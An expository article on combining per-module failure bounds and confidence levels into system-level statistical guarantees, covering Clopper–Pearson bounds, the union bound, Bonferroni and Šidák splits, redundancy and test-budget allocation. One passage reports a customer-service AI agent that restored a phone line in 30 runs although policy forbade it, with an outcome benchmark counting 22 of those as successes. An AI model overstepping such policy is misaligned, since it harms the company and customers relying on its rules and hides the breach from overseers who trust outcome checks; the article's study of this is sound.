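# Combining failure probabilities and confidence levels when module guarantees are estimated from data

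## What does a statistical guarantee for one module say?

Many engineered systems consist of modules, each with its own task and specification. A self-driving car, for example, has a perception module that estimates the car's surroundings from camera and radar signals, a planning module that chooses a path and a speed, and a control module that operates the brakes, throttle and steering. Engineers can seldom prove that a module that contains a neural network always meets its specification, but they can test it many times and derive a statistical guarantee. Under such a guarantee, the module violates its specification with probability at most ε, and the method used to derive this bound yields a correct bound with probability at least 1 − δ. A claim about the whole system then has to combine the ε and δ of every module.

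Estimating a system's reliability from tests of its units is a problem older than machine learning. In *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov treat it as a special statistical problem, separate from estimating the reliability of a single unit. Learned components have made the problem current again. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ask whether and how guarantees for components can propagate and compound into a meaningful claim about the entire system. Any answer has to start from what the guarantee for a single module means.

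### Three modules and 1,000 clean runs

Take a car that follows another car along a road. Its software has three modules with these specifications:

- Perception: throughout a run, the estimated distance to the car ahead stays within half a metre of the true distance.
- Planning: as long as the distance estimate is that accurate, the planned speed leaves enough room to stop.
- Control: the car's actual speed stays within a fixed margin of the planned speed.

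If all three modules meet their specifications on a run, the car keeps a safe distance. Reliability engineers call this a series system, one that works only if every module works. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides an automatic emergency braking system in nearly the same way, into perception, control and the actuator that slows the vehicle. It writes each specification as a contract, an assumption paired with a guarantee. A module breaks its contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, so if a planner's contract assumes an accurate distance, the planner does not break it when the distance it receives is wildly wrong.

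An engineer now tests each of the three modules on 1,000 independent runs and finds no violation.

A module's violation probability p is the true, unknown probability that it breaks its specification on one run. This probability depends on the distribution of runs, so a perception module may have a very different p in snow than on dry motorways. Bensalem and colleagues call this distribution the operational profile. For a classifier, the error probability under that profile equals the "probability of failure on demand", a reliability measure from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

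The failure bound ε is the upper limit on p that the engineer states after the tests. The confidence error δ is the greatest probability that misleadingly good test results put the stated bound below the true p. The confidence level is 1 − δ.

The failure probability concerns whether the module will break its specification on the next run, while the confidence level concerns whether chance made the module look better than it is in the tests already run. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which certifies control policies that a vendor delivers as a black box, separates the two in its acceptance rule. The client sets the largest failure probability it will tolerate and accepts the policy only if the tests' upper bound on the failure probability, at the chosen confidence level, does not exceed that limit.

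### The bound after a clean test campaign

Suppose the module breaks its specification with the same probability p on every run, independently of the other runs. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were greater than ε, that probability would be smaller than (1 − ε)^n. The engineer can therefore choose ε so that any larger p would make a clean campaign as improbable as desired. Setting

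(1 − ε)^n = δ

and solving for ε gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true p exceeds this ε, the probability of a clean campaign is below δ. So if an engineer states "p is at most ε" whenever a campaign is clean, the probability of making a false statement is below δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ε = 0.0030, or 0.30%.

The formula is widely used outside engineering. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. One example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain starting dose. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate of hearing loss under that treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. This is a very weak statement, and Carter and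 Woolson warn against inferring from a few uneventful cases that a treatment is harmless.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean runs needed to reach a target bound: n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the requirements at 95% confidence as 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many runs. When ε is small, the approximation ε ≈ ln(1/δ)/n is accurate enough for most purposes. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, which is the origin of the "rule of three" that no failures in n trials means a bound of about 3/n.

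All of this requires the n runs to be independent. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, describes 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent that never broke the rule that it may make at most one tool call per message. But the runs came from 114 tasks with four trials each, and trials of the same task resemble one another. With the 114 tasks as independent units, Huang's bound at 95% confidence is 2.6%. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic. In simulation, an engineer can make the runs independent. GS and colleagues do this by drawing a fresh initial state and fresh noise for every run and resetting the simulator in between.

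### The bound after some violations

A test campaign need not end clean. For x violations in n runs, the usual choice is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the argument above. It is the value u of the violation probability at which x or fewer violations would have probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, k) · u^k · (1 − u)^(n − k) = δ, where k runs from 0 to x.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. When x = 0, the sum has only one term, (1 − u)^n, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. For x < n, software usually computes u as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. If every run fails (x = n), the bound is 1.

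*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) contains a short proof that a lower bound on the probability of success is valid, and the same argument works for the upper bound u on the probability of violation. The bound u falls below the true p exactly when the observed count is so low that, under p, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ. Let x* be the highest such count. The engineer states a false bound only if the campaign produces x* or fewer violations, which has probability less than δ by the choice of x*. If no such count exists, the engineer cannot state a false bound. The argument holds for every n and every p and needs no large-sample approximation. The bound is conservative because counts are whole numbers, so the actual chance of error is usually somewhat below δ.

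Simpler textbook intervals lack this property. The Wald interval, which relies on a normal approximation, has zero width after a campaign with no violations, so 1,000 clean runs would give an upper bound of exactly zero on p. GS and colleagues reject such approximations for safety work because the resulting intervals contain the true value too rarely when it is close to 0 or 1, and a good module's violation probability is close to 0.

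For 1,000 runs the Clopper–Pearson bounds are:

| Violations in 1,000 runs | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.69% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.66% | 0.92% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 0.84% | 1.12% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.31% | 1.64% |

The first row of the table shows that one data set supports many pairs (ε, δ). A thousand clean runs give a failure bound of 0.30% at 95% confidence and 0.69% at 99.9%, and both pairs are equally correct. A failure bound is therefore incomplete without its confidence level. If the client will tolerate a violation probability of 0.5%, the same thousand runs are enough at 95% or 99% confidence but not at 99.9%.

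Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes δ fifty times smaller but ε only 2.3 times larger, because ε depends on the logarithm of δ. Alternatively, the engineer could keep ε at 0.30% by running about 2,300 clean tests instead of 1,000.

### What the 95% refers to

In "0.30% at 95% confidence", the 95% is a property of the procedure. If engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is at most 0.30%, because in the derivation above p is a fixed number and only the outcome of the test campaign is random.

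Two hypothetical modules show the difference. The first has a true p of 0.4%. A campaign of 1,000 runs on it ends clean with probability 0.996^1000, about 1.8%, and the engineer then states a false bound of 0.30%. After one violation the bound is 0.47%, which is true, and more violations only raise it. The bound is therefore false in 1.8% of all campaigns, well within the permitted 5%, but it is false in every clean campaign. The second module has a true p of 0.1%. The procedure never produces a bound below 0.30%, so its bound for this module is always true. An engineer with a clean campaign does not know which kind of module produced it and cannot tell from the 95% confidence level.

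Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the stated probability applies to a particular interval after the sample is drawn and replied, "The answer is obviously in the negative." *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes this reply and distinguishes the random confidence procedure from the interval it produces on one occasion, which either contains the true value or does not. Turning the result into a degree of belief about p also requires a prior distribution over p.

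The misreading is common among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. More experienced respondents did no better. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire's design, so the exact percentage may be unreliable, but other surveys in the review also found high error rates.

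Even under the long-run reading, the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out. For the car, these assumptions include independent runs, a test distribution that matches the roads it will drive on, and a reliable way to recognise a violation.

### The same pair under other names

Several fields use the pair (ε, δ), each with its own vocabulary. In learning theory, it appears in a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, where "approximately correct" means an error probability of at most ε and "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ that the data support that claim. Bensalem and colleagues write their target guarantee in this form, P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, for both perception components and whole systems. The outer probability belongs to the confidence layer, and err is a probability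 from the failure layer.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use Clopper–Pearson limits to obtain PAC bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. They use the two-sided version, which assigns half of the permitted error δ to a lower limit, so their formula for zero events has δ/2 in place of δ. For 1,000 runs with no harmful answer, this gives an upper limit of 0.37% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.30% for the one-sided version. Anyone comparing published bounds has to check which version each one uses.

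Statisticians and quality engineers call a value a tolerance limit if, with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − ε of a population lies below it. In the example, the engineer fixed the half-metre margin first and then bounded the probability of exceeding it. To get a tolerance limit, the engineer instead records the largest distance error on each of 1,000 runs and uses the largest of these as the margin. With 95% confidence, at least 99.7% of future runs from the same distribution will stay within that margin. This figure again comes from (1 − ε)^n = δ.

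In statistical model checking, engineers simulate a system many times, check each recorded run against a formal specification, and infer a bound on the probability of violation. Vin and colleagues use this approach to find a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds, so a bound of 99.7% on satisfaction corresponds to a failure bound of 0.3%. They define soundness in the frequentist sense, meaning that over many uses of a procedure at confidence level c, at least a fraction c of the bounds it returns are correct. Huang uses the term "risk contract" for a requirement that specifies ε, δ and the distribution of runs together, which is perhaps the most complete way to state the pair.

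### The union bound

One more tool is necessary before anyone can combine modules. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ).

This holds because the sum on the right counts every outcome in which at least one event occurs, and counts it more than once if several events occur together.

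Suppose that perception breaks its specification on 3% of runs and planning on 2%. If the two never fail on the same run, 5% of runs contain a violation. If planning fails only on runs where perception also fails, 3% do. If the failures are independent, 4.94% do. The union bound adds the two rates to give 5%, which is a valid upper limit in all three cases. This is why *R-BED* treats the sum as the safe bound when the overlap between failure pathways is unknown. However, the sum may overstate the risk, and with enough events it can exceed 100% and become useless.

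The union bound applies to events of any kind, so it works in both layers. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to failures in use. Each region of the state space has its own limit on the perception error, and the probabilities of exceeding these limits add up to a bound for the whole trajectory. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies it in the confidence layer. A data set yields a confidence interval for every entry in a table of perception errors, and the union bound limits the probability that any interval misses its true value, however strongly the misses depend on one another. For the car's three modules, adding up separately in each layer turns a failure probability of 0.30% at 95% confidence per module into 0.90% at 85% confidence for the system.

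## How do several module guarantees combine into one for the system?

In a series system, the modules' failure bounds add up, and so do their confidence errors. Suppose the system has m modules, and tests have given module i a failure bound εᵢ at confidence 1 − δᵢ. Then

P(system fails on a run) ≤ ε₁ + … + εₘ + r, with confidence at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δₘ).

The residual r is the probability that the system fails even though every module meets its specification. Huang states the rule as Proposition 6, for a system that has to satisfy several requirements at once. That version has no r because system failure there means that at least one requirement fails. The rule needs no independence assumptions, but all the bounds must refer to the same distribution of runs. For example, adding a perception bound from dry motorways to a control bound from icy roads does not give a valid bound on system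 failure for either kind of road.

### The proof

The proof uses the union bound twice, once in each layer.

The first step is to combine the confidence levels. The bound εᵢ stated from module i's test campaign is wrong if it lies below the true violation probability pᵢ, which happens with probability at most δᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the m stated bounds is wrong is at most δ₁ + … + δₘ. All the bounds are therefore correct with probability at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δₘ).

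**Step 2, the failure layer.** Suppose all the stated bounds are correct. On a new run, the system can fail with or without a module breaking its specification. By the union bound, some module breaks its specification with probability at most p₁ + … + pₘ, which is at most ε₁ + … + εₘ because the stated bounds are correct. Failure without any violation has probability r by definition. The system therefore fails with probability at most ε₁ + … + εₘ + r, as the rule states.

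In 2023 Bensalem and colleagues had two (ε, δ) guarantees for a runtime monitor, one for its judgements within familiar regions of input and one for how often inputs fall in those regions. Although the argument for combining them is short, they left the combination "to be analytically derived as future work".

The car's system bound of 0.90% at 85% confidence follows from this rule, provided r is zero. The 85% is a minimum because Step 1 counts every case where a module's bound is false as a failure, even though the system's bound may still be true. For example, if planning fails on 0.4% of runs but its tests show no failures, its bound of 0.30% is false. If perception and control each fail on only 0.1%, the system still fails on at most 0.6% of runs, which is within its 0.90% bound. Pooling the test counts can therefore give a stronger guarantee.

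### Failures that no module causes

Testing modules one at a time gives no information about r. Suppose the distance estimate is accurate, the planned speed leaves room to stop behind the car ahead, and the controller follows the plan. The car can still crash if a third vehicle cuts in from the next lane, because none of the three specifications covers other lanes.

Huang analyses a gap of the same form in the customer-service runs, where a benchmark checks only whether the agent reached the right outcome. In 30 runs the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, which the company's policy forbids. The benchmark counted 22 of those runs as successes. A bound on outcome failures, however tight, therefore does not bound policy violations. To bound violations, an assessor also has to bound the probability that a run violates policy but passes the outcome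 check. This second bound has its own ε and δ, which are added to the sums.

Vin and colleagues call for a proof that any run on which the combined module contracts hold also satisfies the system's contract. Such a proof can make r zero, but it covers only cases where the contracts' assumptions hold. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) gives an example in which two suppliers' components together keep a system out of a bad state, as long as a third source of failure never occurs. When the designers discover that it can occur, the combined contract no longer covers the real system, and they have to work out how much of the guarantee still holds without the assumption.

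An engineer could also estimate r by testing. But this takes runs of the complete system, and those runs would bound the system's failure probability directly.

### Keeping 95% for the whole system

Few clients would accept 85% confidence. To get 95% for the system, the engineer fixes the total δ at 5% and gives each of the three modules a third of it. This is the Bonferroni split. Each module then needs a bound at 98.33% confidence, and the formula for a clean campaign gives

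ε = 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/1000) = 0.409%.

The three bounds add up to 1.23%. The same 3,000 test runs therefore support both a bound of 0.90% at 85% confidence and a bound of 1.23% at 95% confidence. The shares can also be unequal, which sometimes gives a lower total.

Statisticians use the same split to build simultaneous confidence intervals, a set of intervals that all contain their true values with a stated probability. If each of m intervals has confidence 1 − α/m, they are all correct with probability at least 1 − α (*Multiple testing*, 2026). The split also works within a single calculation. To estimate the sum or difference of two system measures, *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives each measure half of the permitted confidence error.

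Each module's failure bound grows slowly with the number of modules, m. If every module completes n test runs without a failure, each bound is about ln(m/δ)/n. At a total δ of 5%, the logarithm is 3.0 for one module, 4.1 for three and 7.6 for a hundred. The total bound for a hundred modules is large mainly because it sums a hundred terms.

This slow growth lets engineers divide the total confidence error among many intervals. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) model a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for how often the perception module detects the obstacle in each bin. The safety calculation uses every interval, so they must all be correct at once. Each bin therefore receives an equal share of the total confidence error. With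 50 bins and 95% overall confidence, for example, each interval would need 99.9% confidence.

### Independent test data and independent failures

Two independence assumptions can turn the sums into products. People often confuse the one about the test campaigns with the one about what happens on the road.

If the test campaigns are independent, the confidences multiply. An engineer can arrange this by drawing fresh runs for each module. Three bounds at 95% are then all correct with probability at least 0.95³, or 85.7%, instead of the 85% obtained by adding their 5% error probabilities. For 95% confidence in the system, each module needs 0.95^(1/3), or 98.30%, under this rule (the Šidák correction), instead of 98.33%. Vin and colleagues assume independent evidence throughout and multiply confidences. If the engineer scores all three modules on the same 1,000 runs, the campaigns may be dependent,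 and only the bound from adding error probabilities is sure to be valid.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) recommend the product for estimating the many transition probabilities of a system model. They note that it is always better than the union bound, but that the gain shrinks when δ is small or there are many estimates. At a total δ of 5%, each module's share of δ is at most 2.6% larger with the product (Šidák) than with the union bound (Bonferroni), however many modules there are. The effect on ε is even smaller, because ε varies only with the logarithm of δ.

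If the modules fail independently in use, their success probabilities multiply, and the system's failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃). The 2008 contract model uses the same rule, so if one component satisfies its contract with probability α and another with probability β, the pair does so with probability αβ. Testing the modules separately is not evidence that they fail independently in use. Even if two teams test perception and planning on separate runs, fog may make both modules fail on the same journey.

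For the car, with 1,000 clean runs per module and 95% confidence for the system, the options compare as follows:

| Assumption | Confidence per module | Bound per module | System bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 0.409% | 1.226% |
| Independent test data | 98.30% | 0.407% | 1.221% |
| Independent failures in use | 98.33% | 0.409% | 1.221% |
| Both | 98.30% | 0.407% | 1.216% |

Neither assumption is worth defending here, but independence in use matters more when the modules fail often. If four modules each fail on 25% of runs, adding their failure probabilities gives a useless bound of 100% on system failure. If they fail independently, multiplying their success probabilities gives a system failure probability of 68%.

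For a series system, wrongly assuming that modules fail independently is often harmless. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that if two modules tend to fail on the same runs, multiplying their success probabilities underestimates the probability that both succeed. The product is too optimistic only if the failures tend to fall on different runs.

The same paper gives a method that uses dependence between modules without assuming its form. Engineers score all modules on the same runs and count how often each module, each pair and each group of three succeeds. Each frequency gets a Clopper–Pearson interval with a share of δ, so step 1 of the proof is unchanged. Step 2 replaces the sum with a linear program that finds the lowest system success rate among all joint distributions compatible with the intervals. On data from a four-stage chain of AI agents, the guaranteed success rate was 24.6%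 with single and pair frequencies, and 41.2% with groups of three added.

Fitting a standard model of dependence is riskier. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* constructs a case in which three components each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Under a common model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but under another distribution with the same single and pair frequencies, they do so 33.0% of the time. If that other distribution is the true one, more data on single and pair frequencies only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

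### Proofs and assumptions among the modules

If engineers prove that the controller always meets its specification, it adds nothing to either sum, because its violation probability is zero and doesn't have to be estimated from test data. Perception and planning can then share the whole δ. Each gets a bound of 0.37% at 97.5% confidence, and the system bound falls from 1.23% to 0.74%. Cleaveland and colleagues use this approach. Their model of the controller and the car's motion contains every behaviour of the real ones, so the perception estimates can use the whole δ.

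Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that δ can also be split into fewer shares when an action has only two possible outcomes. An interval for the probability of one outcome gives an interval for the other, and the two intervals are right or wrong together, so they need only one share.

A partial proof reduces the number of samples needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that symbolic reasoning has proved correct except on a region of inputs that occurs with probability w. The program's failure probability is then w times the failure probability inside that region, so engineers need to sample only there. Without the proof, they would need about 3 billion samples without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the program fails at most once in a billion uses. If the unproved region contains 0.1% of uses, 3 million are enough. Engineers must know w, and if they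 estimate it from data, that estimate needs a share of δ too.

An assumed figure enters the sums without such support. Suppose a manufacturer states that the brakes fail on at most 0.1% of runs. The engineer can add 0.1% to the system bound and nothing to the confidence error, but the 95% confidence level then holds only if the manufacturer is right. *ScenicProver* lets users enter an assumed probability and confidence for a module, and treats them as if a sound test had produced them.

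Such assumptions are sometimes harder to see than a manufacturer's figure. Within each of Cleaveland and colleagues' bins, the detection probability changes with distance, but the interval from the test data covers only the average. They therefore widen each interval using a fitted logistic curve, which they assume captures the full change. In a simulated braking test without this widening, the method's range contained the observed safety probability only when the bins were very small. Both versions used the Bonferroni split, which protects only against unlucky samples.

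Huang lists evidence that cannot be used in the sums. Passing a fixed test suite does not bound the probability of failure in use unless there is an argument that the suite represents use. A lower bound on a failure probability cannot replace an upper bound. If a software gate blocks a forbidden action, the resulting zero probability of that action applies only to the system with the gate installed.

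### Redundant modules

Suppose the car instead has three perception modules in parallel, and loses track of the car ahead only if all three fail on the same run. Every such run is a failure of each module, so

P(all three fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃).

This holds under any dependence, and no smaller bound does, because the other two modules may fail whenever the most reliable one does.

The confidence in the system's guarantee depends on when the engineer chooses which module's bound to use. If the engineer chooses one module before the tests, only that module's δ reduces the confidence. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound on the failure probability is 0.30% at 95% confidence. If the engineer instead tests all three modules and then reports the smallest bound, the result could be wrong if any of the three bounds is wrong, so the three δ's have to be added.

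If two redundant modules always fail together and their violation probability is just above 0.30%, each campaign of 1,000 runs has a probability of almost 5% of showing no violations and producing a false bound. With two independent campaigns, the probability of at least one false bound is almost 10%, and an engineer who picks the smaller bound will report it. To keep 95% confidence with a free choice among three modules, each bound must hold at 98.33% confidence, which raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.41%.

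The same issue arises in medicine. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) looks at the data before choosing a cut-off for classing patients as low-risk, so it needs risk bounds that hold for all candidate cut-offs at once. It describes the Bonferroni split as the simplest solution but overly conservative, because estimates for neighbouring cut-offs rise and fall together.

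For redundant modules, pooling the data can work better than picking one module's bound. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (2018) shows that pooled evidence can give a much smaller upper bound on the lowest of several means. If all three perception modules had violation probabilities above 0.10%, the probability of getting 3,000 clean runs across three independent campaigns would be below 5%. So an engineer who planned from the start to pool the data can conclude from 3,000 clean runs, with 95% confidence, that at least one module's violation probability is below 0.10%, and therefore that the probability of all three failing is also below 0.10%.

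The bound is far smaller if the engineer assumes that the modules fail independently in use. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) works out this case by splitting the confidence error equally among the networks and multiplying their failure probabilities. For the three perception modules, the product of three bounds of 0.41% is about 7 in 100 million. Without the assumption, the best bound the same tests support is the 0.10% from pooling. The assumption therefore lowers the bound by a factor of more than ten thousand here, compared with 0.005 percentage points for the series system.

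The available evidence is against assuming that modules fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another, some with the same model in both roles and some with two different models. In the same-model pairs, each agent failed on about 39% of missions. If those failures were independent, both agents would fail together on about 15% of missions. But both failed on 90.0% of the missions where either did, which implies that they failed together on about 37% of all missions. Some of this overlap may come from errors passed along in the handoff. But the association fell significantly when the second agent ran a different model, in this arrangement and in two others. Whether the different model came from the same vendor or another one made no significant difference.

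For automated driving, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses setting a separate validation target for each redundant channel, which can reduce the amount of test driving required. This approach requires engineers to either verify that the channels are independent or include their dependence in the statistical model.

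## How should the failure budget and the confidence budget be divided?

Suppose a client wants a series system that fails on at most 1% of runs, at 95% confidence, and the engineer has proved that the residual r is zero. The engineer then has a failure budget of 1% and a confidence budget of 5% to divide among the modules. The sum rule restricts only the totals. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that, for the steps of an agent's run, the union bound alone gives the same system bound however the total is divided. But some divisions need far more testing than others.

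### Dividing ε costs more than dividing δ

A module with failure share εᵢ and confidence share δᵢ needs about

nᵢ ≈ ln(1/δᵢ) / εᵢ

clean test runs. If k modules get equal shares, each needs about (k/ε) · ln(k/δ). The k outside the logarithm comes from dividing ε, and the k inside it from dividing δ. For the client's target, the exact formula gives:

| Modules | Failure share each | Confidence share each | Clean runs per module | Clean runs in total |
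|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.333% | 1.67% | 1,227 | 3,681 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5,296 | 52,960 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 76,006 | 7,600,600 |

When ε and δ are both divided among ten modules, each module needs almost 18 times as many runs as a single module would. Dividing ε raises the number of runs from 299 to 2,995, a factor of about 10. Dividing δ as well raises it to 5,296, a further factor of about 1.8. With a hundred modules, the factors are 100 for ε and 2.5 for δ.

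No statistical method removes the first factor without further assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, consider the easier task of distinguishing a system with failure probability ε from one with 2ε. Even at 2ε, the first failure appears after 1/(2ε) runs on average. With far fewer runs, both systems will probably show no failures, and the tests cannot distinguish them. A module allotted a failure probability of 0.1% therefore needs at least hundreds of runs, and in practice thousands.

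The second factor appears alone when many units must each meet the same, undivided failure limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study gates that let an AI system act only when its prediction looks reliable, with a separate certificate for each category of traffic. In one calculation, the permitted error rate is 10%, the true rate is 5%, and each category should have an 80% chance of passing. With a 5% confidence error, a single category needs 179 test examples. If that same 5% must cover 5, 50 or 500 categories, each category needs 287, 450 or 600 examples, so 500 times as many certificates require only 3.4 times as many examples per category.

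Replacing the Bonferroni split with the Šidák correction also changes little. In *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026), which certifies search results from several subject areas, it lowered one certified bound from 0.709 to 0.693.

### The cheapest division when test costs differ

The budgets are usually divided equally. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk, gives each of three risk components an equal share of the permitted failure probability at every future step, and describes this as easy to implement but not necessarily efficient. If the engineer scores all modules on the same runs, equal shares require the fewest runs, because every module has the same number of runs anyway. If each module has its own test campaign, equal shares may not be the cheapest choice, because the cost per run can differ between modules. A planner may run in simulation for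 almost nothing, while a brake test may need a real car and a track.

Let one run of module i cost cᵢ. The engineer wants to minimise the total cost

C = Σ cᵢ · ln(1/δᵢ) / εᵢ

while the εᵢ add up to ε and the δᵢ add up to δ. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles such problems. At the cheapest division, moving a tiny amount of budget from one module to another saves nothing, so an extra sliver of budget must reduce the cost by the same amount wherever it goes. For the failure budget, differentiating C with respect to εᵢ gives

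cᵢ · ln(1/δᵢ) / εᵢ² = λ for every module,

where λ is a constant. If the confidence shares are equal, the logarithm is the same everywhere and εᵢ is proportional to the square root of cᵢ:

εᵢ = ε · √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₖ).

For the confidence budget, with the εᵢ held fixed, differentiating with respect to δᵢ gives

cᵢ / (εᵢ · δᵢ) = μ for every module,

with another constant μ, so δᵢ is proportional to cᵢ/εᵢ. Both rules give expensive modules larger shares and therefore fewer tests.

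Suppose a perception or planning run costs 1 unit and a control run costs 100. The square roots are 1, 1 and 10, so perception and planning each get a twelfth of the failure budget (0.083%) and control gets ten twelfths (0.83%). The possible plans for the client's target are:

| Failure shares | Confidence shares | Runs of perception and of planning | Runs of control | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
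| Equal | Equal | 1,227 each | 1,227 | 125,154 |
| Equal | Proportional to cᵢ/εᵢ | 2,283 each | 904 | 94,966 |
| Proportional to √cᵢ | Equal | 4,912 each | 490 | 58,824 |
| Proportional to √cᵢ | Proportional to cᵢ/εᵢ | 6,575 each | 380 | 51,150 |
| Optimised together | Optimised together | 5,386 each | 397 | 50,472 |

The square-root rule alone cuts the cost from about 125,000 units to about 59,000. Then dividing δ according to its own rule cuts it by another 13%, and optimising both budgets together hardly improves on that.

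An engineer can save more by dividing ε unequally than by dividing δ unequally. An unequal division of ε can cut the cost by a factor of up to k if one module's tests cost far more than all the others. An unequal division of δ saves at most 27% with three modules, because even a module given the whole 5% needs ln(20)/εᵢ runs. Neither rule saves much if the costs are close together. With costs of 1, 1 and 4, the square-root rule saves 11%.

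### Plans that are cheap but likely to fail

The cost formula assumes that no campaign finds a violation. The square-root plan includes 10,314 runs in total, compared with 3,681 under equal shares, so it has more chances to find one. If each module has a true violation probability of 0.01%, the probability that all three campaigns find no violations is 69% under equal shares but only 36% under the square-root plan. Before relying on the rule, an engineer should therefore check that a module with a low cost per run can plausibly meet its small share.

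Planning for a violation or two makes the modules more likely to pass. With equal shares, a design that still meets its target after one violation per module needs about 1,800 runs of each module instead of 1,227, and all three then pass with a probability of about 96%.

A module needs an even larger share if its true violation probability is only a little below its limit. Priye and colleagues calculated that, for 50 categories and a limit of 10%, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases the required number of examples from 450 to 13,407. The gap between the true error rate and the limit affects this number far more than the number of categories does. They also tested giving more of the confidence error to categories close to passing. When the true error rates were known, the best division increased the traffic covered by certificates by an average of 3.8 percentage points over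 equal shares. When the error rates were estimated from a separate planning sample, the gain fell to 1.1 points, and in easy cases the estimated division did slightly worse than equal shares.

The square-root rule also depends on certifying the modules one by one. Mazumdar's *An Optimum Procedure for Component Testing* (1977) instead accepts or rejects a series system based on the total number of component failures. The cheapest plan then tests every component for the same length of time, even if some cost more to test than others. *On the design of component test plans based on system reliability objectives* (1991) finds that the cheapest plan for pass-or-fail tests likewise gives every component the same number of tests. It argues for planning all component tests together instead of first setting a reliability goal for each component. So an engineer should decide how to combine the results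 before deciding how many tests to run.

### Fixing the shares before the tests

The engineer must fix the confidence shares before seeing the results they apply to. The sum rule's proof requires each module's bound to be wrong with probability at most δᵢ, which holds only if δᵢ does not depend on those results. If the engineer gives the largest share to whichever module did badly, the shares no longer limit the chance of a false bound.

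The failure shares are more flexible. Once the engineer has fixed the δᵢ and the numbers of runs, the test results determine the bounds, which all hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. If the bounds come out at 0.40% for planning and 0.25% for control, instead of the intended 0.33% each, the engineer can still add them.

This flexibility ends when the failure shares help determine the modules themselves. Bastani (2021), in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, builds programs that process lists of handwritten digits. Each learned component answers "unknown" when its confidence is below a threshold, and a larger failure share allows a lower threshold and therefore fewer "unknown" answers. If the same images were used to choose the shares and certify the thresholds, the choice would favour shares that happened to suit those images.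 Bastani therefore tries different shares on one half of the data, then sets and certifies the final thresholds on the other half.

The search covered both each component's share of the failure budget and the numerical error the component could make. It reduced the average rate of "unknown" answers over 20 programs from 13.4% with equal shares to 1.6%, and every program stayed within the 5% failure limit. Bastani divided δ equally throughout, and varying the total δ had almost no effect on the results.

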